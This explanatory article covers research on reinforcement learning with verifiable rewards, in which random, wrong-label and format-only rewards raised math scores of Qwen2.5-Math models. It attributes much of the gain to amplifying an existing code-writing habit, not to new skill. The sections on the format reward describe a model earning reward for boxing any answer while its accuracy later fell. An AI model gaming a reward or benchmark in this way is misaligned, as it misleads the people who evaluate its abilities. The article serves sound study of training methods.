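# Why random and wrong rewards raised the math scores of some language models

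## How a language model is trained by rewarding its answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several answers to one question, an automatic check scores them, and a training algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Mathematics suits the method because a computer can compare a final answer with the known result. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that certain models improved on math tests even when their answers during training were scored at random. On the usual account of RLVR this should not happen, and explaining it requires a closer look at how a training step works.

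### From pretraining to checkable rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probabilities depend on the network's billions of parameters, which training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. After a math problem, it may write a solution, a list of further problems or a forum thread, since all of these follow math problems on the web.

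Most developers then add instruction tuning, further training on requests paired with good replies. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary by a contributor to the Shao study, says much of this tuning consists of getting the model to answer in the style its developers want. RLVR can start from a base model or from an instruction-tuned one.

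The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly relied on a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like an answer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function, a short program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. Correct answers received a fixed reward and all others received none. Accuracy rose modestly for a model of 8 billion parameters, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists rule-based evaluators and executable software tests as other ways to check answers, including outside mathematics. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), developers have since shifted much of their effort from pretraining to the training that follows it, and RLVR is a simple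 and powerful form of that later training.

### One training step

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model as a rule for choosing tokens. A "rollout" is one complete answer the model produces during training.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, each batch had 64 questions. The software sampled 16 rollouts for each question, 1,024 in all, and gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. It then compared each reward with the others in the same group of 16 and used the results to update the model's parameters after every 128 rollouts, or eight times per batch. After that, it discarded the rollouts and sampled new ones from the updated model.

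The comparison within the group produces a number called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards vary. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

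Suppose that one rollout out of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the other fifteen earn 0. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.242. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, which is √15, or about +3.87. Each of the others gets (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about −0.26. Before rounding, the 16 advantages sum to exactly zero, as they do in every group, whatever the rewards.

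A lone success gets a much larger advantage than one of many. If eight of the 16 rollouts succeed, each success gets only +1 and each failure gets −1. A reward of 10 instead of 1 would give the same advantages. If all the rewards in a group are equal, they have no spread, so the algorithm sets the advantages to zero and the group contributes nothing to training. This happens with every group when the check is so strict that no rollout ever passes.

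GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses an additional network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each reward with the group's average instead. GRPO is also crude, because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. When the final answer is correct, even a mistaken line in the middle of the solution gets credit.

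### The objective and the clip rule

The update changes the parameters so as to increase this quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

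Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the current model, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the model that produced the rollouts. The question is $x$, the $i$-th rollout is $y_i$, its length in tokens is $|y_i|$, and its $t$-th token is $y_{i,t}$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over questions and sampled rollouts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of a token, given everything before it, divided by its probability at sampling time. A ratio of 1.1 means the token has become 10% more likely. The last term, with strength $\beta$, penalizes differences from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Shao and colleagues set it to zero, partly because the penalty would have complicated their analysis.

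The function clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) returns ρ if it lies between the two limits and otherwise returns the nearer limit. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the clip for PPO because several updates on the same samples could otherwise change a policy too much. A typical ε is 0.2. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, training averaged 0.82 with the clip at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty.

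Take a token whose probability was 0.50 at sampling time. With ε at 0.2 the limits are 0.40 and 0.60. What the token contributes to the next update depends on the sign of the advantage and on where its probability now stands:

| Advantage | Probability below 0.40 | Between 0.40 and 0.60 | Above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | push up | push up | no push |
| Negative | no push | push down | push down |

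The minimum in the formula produces this pattern. Once a token's probability has moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favors, the objective gives no incentive to move it further. If the probability has moved in the opposite direction, the objective still pushes it back. Because all tokens share the same parameters, updates for other tokens can still move this token's probability past 0.60.

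At the first update after sampling, the old and new models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so clipping never affected its training run. With eight updates per batch, clipping can take effect from the second update on. Researchers later disagreed about whether it then favors some kinds of answer even when the rewards are random.

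Researchers have modified nearly every part of this method, and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sorts the variants into changes to optimization and changes to sampling. One variant, DAPO, which appears in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), has separate lower and upper clip limits and discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

### Why a random reward should teach nothing

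The GRPO formula is meant to raise the average reward that the model earns. Suppose the reward is 1 with some fixed probability γ and 0 otherwise, whatever the answer. A model that solves every problem then earns γ on average, and so does a model that writes gibberish. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues pointed out in a 2025 research note that all policies look equally good under a random reward, so no change to the policy can improve its performance. The gradient, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the average reward fastest, is therefore zero.

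The algebra is short. The standard formula for the gradient averages the reward times the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely. When the reward is independent of the answer, its average γ comes out in front:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\gamma\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 however the parameters change, so the remaining factor is zero. Shao and colleagues derived the same result for GRPO without clipping, where the expected update is zero because a random advantage averages zero and is independent of the text.

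Subtracting the group mean keeps random rewards from favoring correct answers, even when the model usually answers correctly. Most of the rewarded rollouts are then correct, but so are most of the unrewarded ones, and the algorithm makes those less likely.

The argument applies only to rewards that are independent of the answer. A reward for matching a particular wrong answer depends on what the model writes and has a gradient of its own. One would expect this reward to lower the scores.

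Even with an average of zero, a single run can change the model substantially. With 16 fair coin tosses, the chance that all the rewards in a group are equal is 1 in 32,768, so almost every group has nonzero advantages and changes the model. Suppose ten of 16 rollouts begin by restating the question, and chance rewards seven of those ten and one of the other six. The rewarded rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. The advantages add up to +4 for the rollouts that restate the question and −4 for the others, so the update tends to make restating more common. The opposite rewards were just as likely, but the next batch comes from the changed model, and nothing pulls that model back to where it began. Similarly, a player who bets a dollar on each of 100 fair coin tosses wins nothing on average but typically ends about ten dollars up or down.

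Oertell and colleagues note that, in theory, the training curve should be flat when averaged over many runs with different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a run's chance events). A single curve may rise or fall. When Shao and colleagues switched the clip off, their random-reward curves rose or fell depending on the seed. One rising curve is therefore weak evidence that a random reward has a systematic effect.

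### The models and the tests

Most of the evidence comes from four groups of models. Qwen2.5 is a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen2.5-Math is a version trained further on mathematics. Llama 3 comes from Meta. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that also publishes its training data, so outsiders can look up what an OLMo model was trained on, while for Qwen they have to infer it. Shao and colleagues trained ten models. In names such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last number is the parameter count in billions.

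| Family | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B, 7B | none |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B, 7B | none |
| Llama 3 | 3.2-3B, 3.1-8B | 3.2-3B-Instruct, 3.1-8B-Instruct |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 7B-SFT |

The main test is MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, so each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points. The AMC test takes its questions from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students, and AIME is the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A year of AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than three percentage points. Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts per question on both AMC and AIME to reduce noise. They used the AIME papers from 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 questions came out after the knowledge cutoff of all ten models.

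These are small models and old tests. When *DeepSeekMath* appeared in early 2024, GPT-4 solved 52.9% of the MATH problems without tools, and 51.7% from a 7-billion-parameter model was a notable result. In October 2026, *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, which still uses GRPO as its baseline, reported 80.0% on the 2023 AMC problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and such tests have long been too easy for the leading systems. These models and tests are of interest now only because the experiments used them. A run on this scale took Shao and colleagues about a day on eight A100 graphics processors, so they could repeat it with one reward after another.

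Ordinary accuracy, with one answer per question, is called pass@1. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a 10% chance of solving a certain problem in one attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. *Mirage or Method?* uses pass@k to measure how well a pretrained model fits a task before any reinforcement learning. If training mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, pass@1 can rise a lot while pass@k barely changes. In a mild example of this, the rollout-agreement study's variant of GRPO beat the plain version by 6.0 points at pass@1 and by 2.1 points at pass@4.

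## The experiments in which random and wrong rewards raised math scores

In the spring of 2025, several research groups found that RLVR could work with much less supervision than people had thought necessary. Interconnects described several new papers that reported most of the usual math gains from training on a single example, training without an answer check, or just drawing more samples from the base model. Most of these papers used Qwen2.5 models. Shao and colleagues started from these results and asked how little information a reward can carry and still help.

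### What researchers already knew

One-example RL, a method from Wang and colleagues, trains a model on one math question and its correct answer for the whole run. One question cannot cover the algebra, geometry and number theory in a test like MATH-500. If the score still rises by 20 points or more, the model must already have had most of the mathematics it needed.

Other groups trained models without using known answers. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from Zuo and colleagues, trains on the test questions without their answers and rewards each rollout that matches the model's most common answer. EMPO, a confidence-based method from the same spring, rewards a model when its sampled answers vary less in meaning. Neither result is very strange, because an answer that a model gives many times is more likely to be right than one it gives once, so agreement can roughly stand in for correctness.

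The Interconnects commentator had attributed the results of much of this work to formatting, meaning that the models were partly learning to present their answers properly. Shao and colleagues included a reward for format alone, which helps test how much formatting explains.

### The five rewards

The training questions came from DeepScaleR, a public collection of math problems with known answers. Shao and colleagues ran GRPO for 300 steps with the batches of 64 questions and 16 rollouts per question described earlier. The learning rate, which scales each change to the parameters, stayed at 5 × 10⁻⁷. They left out both the KL penalty and an entropy term, which is an addition to the objective that acts on how spread out the model's choices are. They changed only the reward between runs, except that the incorrect-label run also needed its own selection of questions.

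| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | its final answer is correct |
| Majority vote | its final answer matches the most common of 64 answers that the untrained model gave |
| Format | it contains at least one non-empty `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command for a framed answer |
| Incorrect label | its final answer matches a particular wrong answer |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads (probability 0.5 in the main runs) |

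"Untrained" here means before RLVR. The majority-vote labels stay fixed during training, even if the model's most common answer later changes. The format reward doesn't depend on what is in the box, but it does reward following instructions to some degree, because the standard Qwen2.5-Math prompt asks for the final answer in a box.

Shao and colleagues wanted wrong labels that the model might plausibly produce, so they took the majority-vote labels and kept only the questions where those labels differed from the known answers. A rollout is rewarded only if its answer matches the wrong label. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a study from July 2025, also includes a different reward, called "inverted", that rewards every wrong answer.

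Suppose that six of 16 rollouts match the wrong label, three are correct and seven give other wrong answers. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. The six matching rollouts get an advantage of +1.29 and all the others get −0.77, so GRPO penalizes the three correct solutions as much as the seven with other wrong answers. On the face of it, this training should make a model worse at math.

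### Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500. All five rewards raised the score, most of them within the first 50 steps:

| Reward | Score at step 150 | Score at step 300 | Total gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
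| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 |

The step-300 scores are smoothed over ten training steps. On a 500-question test with scores near 50%, the standard error from the choice of questions is a little over two points, so chance in which questions were chosen can't explain any of these gains.

The gain from random rewards was about three quarters as large as the gain from ground truth. The difference of 7.7 points comes to some 38 problems out of 500, so Shao and colleagues are generous when they say, in the abstract of their February 2026 revision, that the random-reward gain nearly matches the ground-truth gain. Random rewards also worked more slowly than the others. Their score was still climbing in the second half of the run, when the ground-truth score had leveled off, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

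The format reward raised scores at first, but they later fell by about eight points. A model can earn this reward by putting any text in a box, so the reward gives it no reason to stay accurate once it has learned the format. At step 150, the gain was 22.0 points, compared with 28.8 for ground truth. Formatting, along with whatever else changed in that run, could therefore account for as much as three quarters of the ordinary RLVR gain at that point.

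These figures changed while the work was in progress. In late May 2025, about two weeks before the paper came out, Interconnects reported gains of 24.6 points for ground truth, 23.2 for majority vote, 21.2 for incorrect labels, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random rewards. Format rewards produced a larger gain than random rewards in that set but a smaller one in the paper, so their ranking evidently depends on details of the run, such as when it ends. In both sets, ground truth produced the largest gain, and random and incorrect-label rewards each produced gains of more than 15 points.

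The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 36.2% and also gained from every reward. Random rewards took longer to raise its score, which changed little before step 100.

### How wrong labels might still help

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why the incorrect-label reward did not do the expected damage. Many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so a rollout that reaches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. The label also works partly as a format reward, because a rollout cannot match the label if the checker cannot extract its answer. In slides about the project, they add that a few of the "wrong" labels are variants of the correct answer that the answer-extraction software failed to recognize.

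In one of the paper's sample solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was asked to write 999 in base six. It described the right procedure but answered 4323 instead of 4343. If 4323 were the training label, the reward would favor a solution that is correct except for one digit.

One weakness of this argument is that a solution in the same group that reached 4343 by the same procedure would get a negative advantage. Rewarding near misses improves the model's reasoning only if the rollouts that match the label are better, on average, than those that don't. That is plausible, because the label is the model's most common answer, and the rollouts that miss it include rambling or unfinished ones as well as correct ones. The formatting argument is stronger, since an unreadable answer never earns the reward. Shao and colleagues offer all of these reasons as hypotheses and did not test them separately.

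The incorrect-label reward is the majority-vote reward applied only to questions where the majority answer is wrong. The majority-vote run used those same wrong labels, plus correct labels for the questions where the model's most common answer was right. Without the correct labels, the gain was only three points smaller (24.1 against 27.1), so most of the majority-vote reward's benefit to this model can't have depended on the labels being right. Both rewards favor the answer the model already gives most often, as the confidence-based methods do.

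This kind of explanation doesn't work for the random reward, which doesn't depend on the format, the popularity of the answer or anything else in the text.

### Changing the odds of the coin

Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward run with the probability of a reward, γ, set to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. At 0 the model did not change, as expected when all rewards are equal. At every other setting, the MATH-500 score fluctuated for a while and then rose, eventually by 15 to 20 points. The value of γ affected how soon the score rose. Once a model had reached a high score, further training on random rewards did not lower it.

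The four nonzero settings produce quite different signals. At 0.3, a typical group has a few rewarded rollouts with advantages of about +1.5 and many unrewarded ones at about −0.65. At 0.7, it has many rewarded rollouts at about +0.65 and a few unrewarded ones at about −1.5. Both settings led to similar scores, which suggests that the result does not depend on a particular balance of positive and negative advantages.

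The run with a reward probability of 0.001 is the most surprising. A step has 1,024 rollouts, so on average only about one of them receives a reward. The chance that a group of 16 contains any reward is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, so on average about one of the 64 groups contains a reward and the other 63 contribute nothing. In roughly 36% of steps, no rollout receives a reward. Over 250 steps the model would have received about 256 random rewards for 256,000 solutions, yet its score rose by at least 15 points.

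Such a small number of rewards can have a visible effect partly because the only rewarded response in a group gets a large advantage, the +3.87 calculated earlier. This explains why the model changed, but not why its scores improved.

One upward curve is weak evidence that a random reward raises scores, and the sweep shows only one curve for each probability. If every run were as likely to drift down as up, all four would still rise by luck one time in 16. Shao and colleagues provide stronger evidence by also training with several random seeds under the standard settings, where the runs gained consistently. They attribute the upward trend to a bias that clipping introduces, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. The run at 0.001 is hard to explain by clipping, because nearly all its rollouts had zero advantage, which left the clip little to act on.

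### AMC and the two AIME papers

Scores on the AMC questions followed the same trend, but the size of the gains is uncertain. The text of the paper's first version gives AMC gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B of 13.8 points from format rewards, 24.1 from incorrect labels and 21.4 from random rewards. These figures are identical to the model's MATH-500 gains, which is almost certainly a copying error, since two different tests are very unlikely to match exactly on three rewards. The paper otherwise presents this model's AMC results as curves, which rise for all five rewards. The only separate AMC figure in the text is for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gained just 4.9 points from random rewards.

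On AIME 2024, the 7B model gained 15.3 points with ground-truth rewards, 10.3 with format rewards, and 10.2 each with incorrect-label and random rewards. A gain of 10.2 points is about 24 more correct attempts out of 240.

Most of the gains from spurious rewards disappeared on AIME 2025. Ground truth kept a clear lead, while the effects of the other rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. Even that gain is less than half of what the spurious rewards produced on AIME 2024. The 0.4-point loss is about one attempt in 240, and Shao and colleagues warn that AIME differences of less than about two points may mean nothing.

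The two exams have the same format and are meant for the same students, but the 2025 questions are newer than any of the models' training data. Shao and colleagues think spurious rewards only draw out knowledge a model already has, and they speculate that these rewards help less on the 2025 questions because those questions are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes misleading RL results to contamination, meaning the presence of test questions in the pretraining data. The AIME gap is consistent with both explanations. It is evidence against the idea that random rewards made the model better at mathematics in general, though the test is too small to be conclusive.

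### Eight other models

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models with the same settings and the same five rewards. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models behaved much like the math-trained ones. Both improved clearly on MATH-500 and AMC with every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably, especially in smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B began at 41.6%, and its largest gain was 34.4 points. Shao and colleagues conjecture that larger models keep more knowledge from pretraining that a spurious reward can bring out.

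Outside the Qwen family the effect mostly failed to appear:

- OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points from ground truth. No other reward raised its score by more than 0.4 points.
- OLMo2-7B-SFT, the instruction-tuned version, started at 21.4%. It improved substantially with ground truth and got worse with the format and incorrect-label rewards.
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8%. Its best gain was 7.4 points, and it gained only from informative rewards. The worst of the other training signals cost it 11.5 points.

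OLMo2-7B is a more informative comparison than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gained so little from correct rewards that random ones would not be expected to help much. OLMo2-7B had plenty of room to improve and did improve with correct rewards, so its flat results with spurious rewards do not mean that the training setup failed on it.

On AIME the pattern was similar but noisier. Of these eight models, only the two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made notable gains with at least one of the rewards. The Llama model made notable gains only with ground-truth or majority-vote rewards, while Qwen2.5-7B gained even from incorrect labels.

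Models from the same family tended to respond alike, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining data decides the outcome. Their main example is code reasoning, which works well for the Qwen2.5-Math models but which the other families lack or use badly. Family doesn't fully determine the response, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) later got large gains from random rewards in some OLMo models, depending on how far the models' pretraining had progressed.

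Three other models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, had already been trained with reinforcement learning before the experiment. They improved little with nearly any reward, and the two Qwen models improved little even with ground-truth rewards. Shao and colleagues suspect that the earlier training had used up the available gains. If so, the base models improved so much because they had not yet made the easy gains that any of several rewards can produce.

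### Weak supervision outside the Qwen family

The same comparison cast doubt on some of the results that had prompted the study. Shao and colleagues ran TTRL and one-example RL on all ten models. Both methods worked well on the Qwen models, with gains they describe as matching those from ground truth. One-example RL, for instance, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points. On the Llama and OLMo models, the two methods often produced no gain.

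These failures are less conclusive than the successes, because Shao and colleagues did not tune either method for each model. They kept the original TTRL settings. For one-example RL, they used the same training question for every model, although Wang and colleagues had noted that different models may need different questions, and they left out the original method's entropy term. Such choices can greatly affect scores. Their one-example version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the model that Wang and colleagues had released scored 71.2% when Shao and colleagues tested it. A Llama or OLMo model might also do better with settings tuned for it.

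TTRL also differs from the majority-vote reward in ways that make their scores hard to compare. TTRL trains on the test questions, while the majority-vote runs used a much larger, separate set. Unlike the majority-vote runs, it also updates its labels as the model changes.

At the time, many researchers tested new training methods mainly or only on Qwen models, which were freely available and performed well. In a summary published with the paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Shao and colleagues recommend testing on several model families and including spurious rewards as controls. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a new reward that adds 20 points on MATH-500 has done no better than rewards assigned at random.

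## The view that training amplified a habit of writing code

A model's math score can rise without the model learning any mathematics. If a model answers questions in two styles and is right more often in one of them, training that makes that style more common will raise the score, even if the model gets no better at using either. Shao and colleagues proposed that something like this happened in the Qwen2.5-Math models with code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program as part of its solution and then writes what the program would print, without running it.

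Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, but they might still shift it from one existing habit toward another. The proposal also explains why the effect depends on the model, since training can't amplify a useful habit that a model doesn't have. In a plain-language summary for ICML, Shao and colleagues say that making the code-writing style more common can improve benchmark scores without teaching the model new reasoning skills.

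### Programs that nobody runs

One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with the distance formula, wrote that it would compute the result in Python, and produced a short program with these last lines:

```python
distance = math.sqrt(dx**2 + dy**2)
print(distance)
```

Below the program, the model wrote the output, 10.816653826391969. Shao and colleagues had not connected the model to a Python interpreter, so it predicted this number token by token, like the rest of its text. All the digits are correct. The model then went back to prose, simplified √117 to 3√13 and gave that as its answer.

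The program contributed little in this case because the answer came from the algebra after the output. A model that could not predict any decimals of √117 could have written the same algebra. In another sample, the model correctly converted a point to polar coordinates by hand before writing a program to confirm the result. On the base-six question, however, the model took its answer directly from the invented output, 4323, which has one wrong digit.

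Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, came across the same habit while studying how developers copy one another's models. They asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged, and it wrote a program that accounted for the repeated E but not the repeated L. The model correctly predicted that the program would output 2,520, but the right answer is 1,260. Code reasoning can therefore fail because the program is wrong, as it was here, or because the model mispredicts the output of a correct program.

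The wording of a question affects whether the model writes code. When Shao and colleagues changed the 999 in the base-six question to 1000, 998 or 100, the model still wrote a program and got all three right. They then asked how to write a count of 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5. The model treated this as a base-six problem but solved it correctly in prose. With the new wording, it also got 998 right but 100 wrong. For 999, the model succeeded in prose after failing with code, but these are only seven answers in total.

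Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model saw many solutions with code during pretraining and writes code when a question resembles those examples. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) makes this plausible. It says that Alibaba's developers pretrained the models on a large amount of synthetic math data from an earlier model, and that the series supports tool-integrated reasoning, in which a model writes code and separate software runs it. Records of this reasoning contain programs followed by their real outputs, so a model trained on them would learn to write both. Interconnects also suggests that synthetic data of this kind may be the source. It reports that on one such calculation, OpenAI's o3, working without code, was right to about eight decimal places, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model went wrong at the fourth. Alibaba has not published the training data, so this explanation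 of the habit remains an inference.

### Models that code well, badly or not at all

To measure the habit, Shao and colleagues counted the answers that contained the word "python". Four of their ten models wrote code on MATH-500 before training:

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
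| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The 28.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from the paper's introduction. The paper's table gives 35.0%, which is probably a mistake. A model's overall score must equal the average of its two accuracies, weighted by how often it uses each style. With 28.0%, that average is 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0, or 49.4%, which is the model's actual starting score. With 35.0%, it would be 51.8%. In the table's other three rows, the weighted average matches the starting score. Since 35.0% is also the share of answers in prose, someone may have copied the wrong number.

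For the two Qwen2.5-Math models, answers that use code are much more accurate than those that don't. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT use code in almost all their answers and are less accurate with it than without it. The evidence for this lower accuracy is limited because the two models wrote so few answers in prose. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 39, of which 24 were right, and OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote ten, of which four were right.

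The other six models (the four Llamas, OLMo2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) wrote no code. Since OLMo2-7B is the base model for OLMo2-7B-SFT, the SFT model must have picked up the habit of writing code during instruction tuning.

This grouping matches many of the results under spurious rewards. The Qwen2.5-Math models, whose code works, improved with every reward. The Llama models and OLMo2-7B had no code-writing habit to amplify, and spurious rewards mostly left their scores unchanged or lowered them. Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception, because format and incorrect-label rewards clearly raised its score even though it writes no code.

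### Which questions improved

Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code more often as its score rose during training. Under every reward except the random one, the share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within the first 15 steps. Under random rewards, both the score and the use of code rose more slowly, and code eventually appeared in 95.6% of answers.

With ground-truth rewards, the GRPO formula explains the initial rise. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, six of the ten with code are correct and two of the six in prose are correct. Half the group earns a reward, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +2 for code and −2 for prose, so the update makes code more likely. *Echo Chamber* (2025) studied this kind of amplification in models whose pretraining data included math solutions written as Python functions. A random reward gives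 neither style an advantage on average, and researchers dispute why code use rises in that case.

Two curves that rise together may have a common cause, so Shao and colleagues looked at individual questions. They sorted the 500 test questions by the style the model used before training and at step 150. These are the results for random rewards, with a few misprinted group sizes corrected from the totals in the published diagram:

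| Style before and after | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy at step 150 | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | 268 | 61.2% | 57.8% | −9 |
| Code, then prose | 57 | 59.6% | 71.9% | +7 |
| Prose, then code | 142 | 23.9% | 69.0% | +64 |
| Prose, then prose | 33 | 45.5% | 93.9% | +16 |

The model gained 78 correct answers overall, and 64 of them, or 82%, came from questions where it switched from prose to code. That share was 75% for format rewards, 59% for incorrect labels, 50% for majority vote and 25% for ground truth. Shao and colleagues report an average share of 58.3% across the five, and an average gain of 23.5 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the switch from prose to code accounts for 78.7% of the gain.

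Qwen2.5-7B shifted in the opposite direction, from code to prose. Questions on which it made that switch account for 93.9% of the gain, as one would expect from a model that does better in prose. That figure covers only the rewards that changed the model's style, so it leaves out gains that came without such a change.

These percentages show which questions the gains came from, but they do not prove that switching to code caused the gains. In the random-reward run, accuracy rose by 45.1 points on questions where the model switched from prose to code and by 48.5 points on questions where it kept using prose. If code were the only thing that helped, accuracy on the questions that stayed in prose should not have risen, but it also rose by at least 34 points in each of the other four runs. The questions that switched account for so much of the total gain partly because they made up 142 of the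 175 that began in prose.

By step 150, prose answers had become more accurate than answers with code. In the random-reward run, 80.0% of the prose answers were correct, compared with 61.7% of those with code. Prose was also ahead under the other four rewards, by 5 to 11 points. Some of this lead probably reflects selection, since the questions the model still answered in prose may have been the ones that suited prose. In the random-reward run, initial accuracy was 45.5% on the questions that stayed in prose and 23.9% on those that switched to code. Even so, it is hard to argue that code was simply the better method for this model.

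### Forcing, rewarding and banning Python

Shao and colleagues also changed the amount of code directly, which is a better test of cause and effect. In the simplest experiment they did no training. They made each model begin its answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." and measured the MATH-500 score again:

| Model | Change in points | Usual start | Forced Python start |
|---|---|---|---|
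| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8% | 8.2% |

One sentence that forced Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write code raised its score by 70% as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards did. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by more than half, presumably because that model has had little practice at predicting program output. The directions of these changes mostly agree with the earlier measurements, since forcing code helped the two models whose code was already good and hurt the two whose code was already bad. Qwen2.5-1.5B is again an exception, though its ten-point gain started from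 just 15 correct answers in 500. Shao and colleagues suspect that it is better at code than Qwen2.5-7B, but they can't explain why, because the two models share their pretraining data.

The gain of 15.0 points may not be due to code alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to its prompt, and some prompts unrelated to code also raise its score. The losses in other models are harder to attribute to prompt sensitivity, because they correspond closely to how well each model codes.

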